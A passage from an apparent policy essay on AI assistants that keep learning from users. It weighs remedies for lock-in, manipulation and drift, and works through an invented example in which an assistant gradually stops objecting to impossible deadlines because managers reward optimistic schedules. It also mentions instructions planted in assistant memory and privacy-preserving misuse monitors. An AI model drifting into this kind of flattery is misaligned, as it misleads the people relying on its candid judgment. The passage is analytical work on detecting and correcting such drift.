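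To train a new adapter, the customer therefore needs the records the old one learned from. She could also train the new model on the old assistant's answers to a set of questions, if the old supplier's terms allowed it. A portability law that covered only the adapter file would help her little.

### A learner that belongs to its user

Gwern would remove the company from the loop. His "guardian angel" is a model of one person that would update its weights as she works. It would also keep a detailed log on her side, which she could reuse when a better base model came out. She would decide what is worth doing, and copies of her model would do most of it.

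The model's questions to her matter because a learner trained only on recordings has examples only of situations the person got into, and may not be able to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the learner has a 1% chance of going wrong at each one, and after its first mistake it gets every remaining step wrong. On average it will get about 11 steps wrong. If the person has corrected it after its own mistakes and it has learned to recover at once, the average falls to half a step.

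Gwern expects such a model to be harder to trick than an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot obeys whatever text it is given, no matter who wrote it, whereas a model of one person should refuse to send her passwords to a stranger because she would find the request absurd. He has not shown that this works, and he says guardian angels cannot solve the larger problems of AI alignment.

Under this design, the company could no longer choose the reward or use what the model has learned to keep the user from leaving. The user would pay more, her model wouldn't learn from other people, and she could still train it to flatter her. She would also depend on someone else for the base model. Large developers could resist by not letting customers download or retrain their best models, so she might have to use a weaker open-weight one.

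### One workplace assistant

Most of these rules deal with only part of the problem.

| Remedy | Lock-in | Manipulation | Drift | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved change plan | No effect | Helps if the plan fixes the reward | Limits foreseen changes | Write a vague plan |
| Fixed reference and rollback | No effect | Helps if tests cover flattery | Strong for behaviour that is tested | Keep moving the reference |
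| Mathematical guarantee | No effect | Helps only with measurable behaviour | Strong, but so far only at small scale | Choose an easy standard |
| Readable notes | Helps if customers can export them | People can spot planted instructions | Easy to correct | Write too many notes to read |
| Inspections and resident evaluators | Little effect | Help if they can see the reward | Help | Hide versions or choose friendly evaluators |
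| Incident reports | No effect | Miss harm that users enjoy | Help after the event | Stop measuring |
| Barrier and free consent | Little effect | Little effect within one account | Stop some lessons from spreading | Use summaries or artificial examples |
| Payment | No effect | No effect | No effect | Raise the price, then offer a discount |
| Portable notes and records | Strong | Make it easier to leave | No effect | Export in an awkward format |
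| User-owned learner | Strong | Removes the company's motive | No effect by itself | Withhold the best base models |

Suppose Alder, the invented chatbot company, sells an assistant to an engineering firm with 400 staff. The assistant drafts emails and project schedules. Every night Alder trains the firm's adapter to produce more drafts like the ones staff accepted that day, and it merges some of what the adapter learned into its shared model.

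Managers like schedules that promise an early finish, so the assistant slowly learns not to object to impossible deadlines. The tested version objected to 90% of a set of 500 impossible schedules, and each night's training lowers that rate by 0.3 percentage points. As with CodeBot, comparing each version only with the previous night's would miss the change. When each version is compared with the tested one instead, the drop passes a five-point limit after 17 nights, and Alder restores an earlier adapter.

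After the rollback, the assistant will drift in the same direction again if Alder keeps rewarding accepted drafts. To prevent this, Alder has to change the reward, for example by giving credit when a project finishes on time. That information may take months to arrive, so the assistant will learn more slowly. An evaluator who could see the reward might have predicted the drift, even though testing the first version alone would have found nothing wrong.

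Neither measure would help the firm switch suppliers. To switch, it needs its notes, the records of its staff's corrections, its own set of test schedules, and a contract that lets it use them to train another supplier's model. If it tried such training once a year, it would know what switching would cost before it had to negotiate a new price.

The best combination for this product would start with readable notes and use an adapter only for skills that notes could not teach. Alder would compare each adapter with a fixed reference, on tests that the firm and an outside evaluator helped choose. The firm would own its records. Alder would put a lesson into the shared model only with the firm's consent and after testing it for the next general release. These measures would reduce lock-in, manipulation and drift without new mathematics.

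Competition would affect each part differently. Alder would probably keep the reference tests and old versions, since customers complain when an assistant suddenly gets worse, but it would have much less reason to allow exports. It might also lose business by changing the reward, because a competitor's assistant that agreed with managers could seem better in a four-week trial. A large customer can insist on good terms in its contract, but a consumer or a firm with ten employees usually cannot. Rules on exports and outside checks of the reward would therefore have to apply to every supplier, or the careful ones would be at a disadvantage.

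### Where the remedies conflict

Monitoring conflicts most directly with privacy, because evaluators who want to know why an assistant changed may need to read the conversations it learned from, including some that people have a right to erase.

Goemans and colleagues discuss a compromise for cloud AI services, in which software keeps records for inspection only when it detects signs of serious misuse. Suppose 10 of every million sessions involve such misuse, and a filter catches 95% of them but also flags one innocent session in 1,000. Per million sessions, it will flag about 1,000 innocent ones and fewer than 10 harmful ones. If inspectors also require an unusual burst of computing, which occurs in half of the harmful sessions and 1% of the innocent ones, they will read about 10 innocent sessions and 5 harmful ones. The second requirement protects the privacy of more innocent users but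 misses about half of the misuse. Goemans and colleagues think combined signals are the most promising approach, but they doubt whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially practical.

Portability can weaken security. If someone has planted an instruction in an assistant's memory, a customer who switches suppliers may carry the instruction with her. The new supplier should screen the memory before using it, but this gives another company a reason to read it.

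A barrier between customers also makes some faults harder to find, because each firm may think it is the only one affected. If the firms agreed to share their test scores, Alder could compare them to look for a pattern without merging the firms' adapters or reading their records.

This conflict is most severe when users own the learner. A secure server that prevents its operator from reading a tax adviser's files also prevents the operator from noticing another customer using it to plan a fraud. Governments could still investigate the fraud, as they do when criminals use ordinary computers, but they would have few chances to stop a dangerous learner before it did harm.
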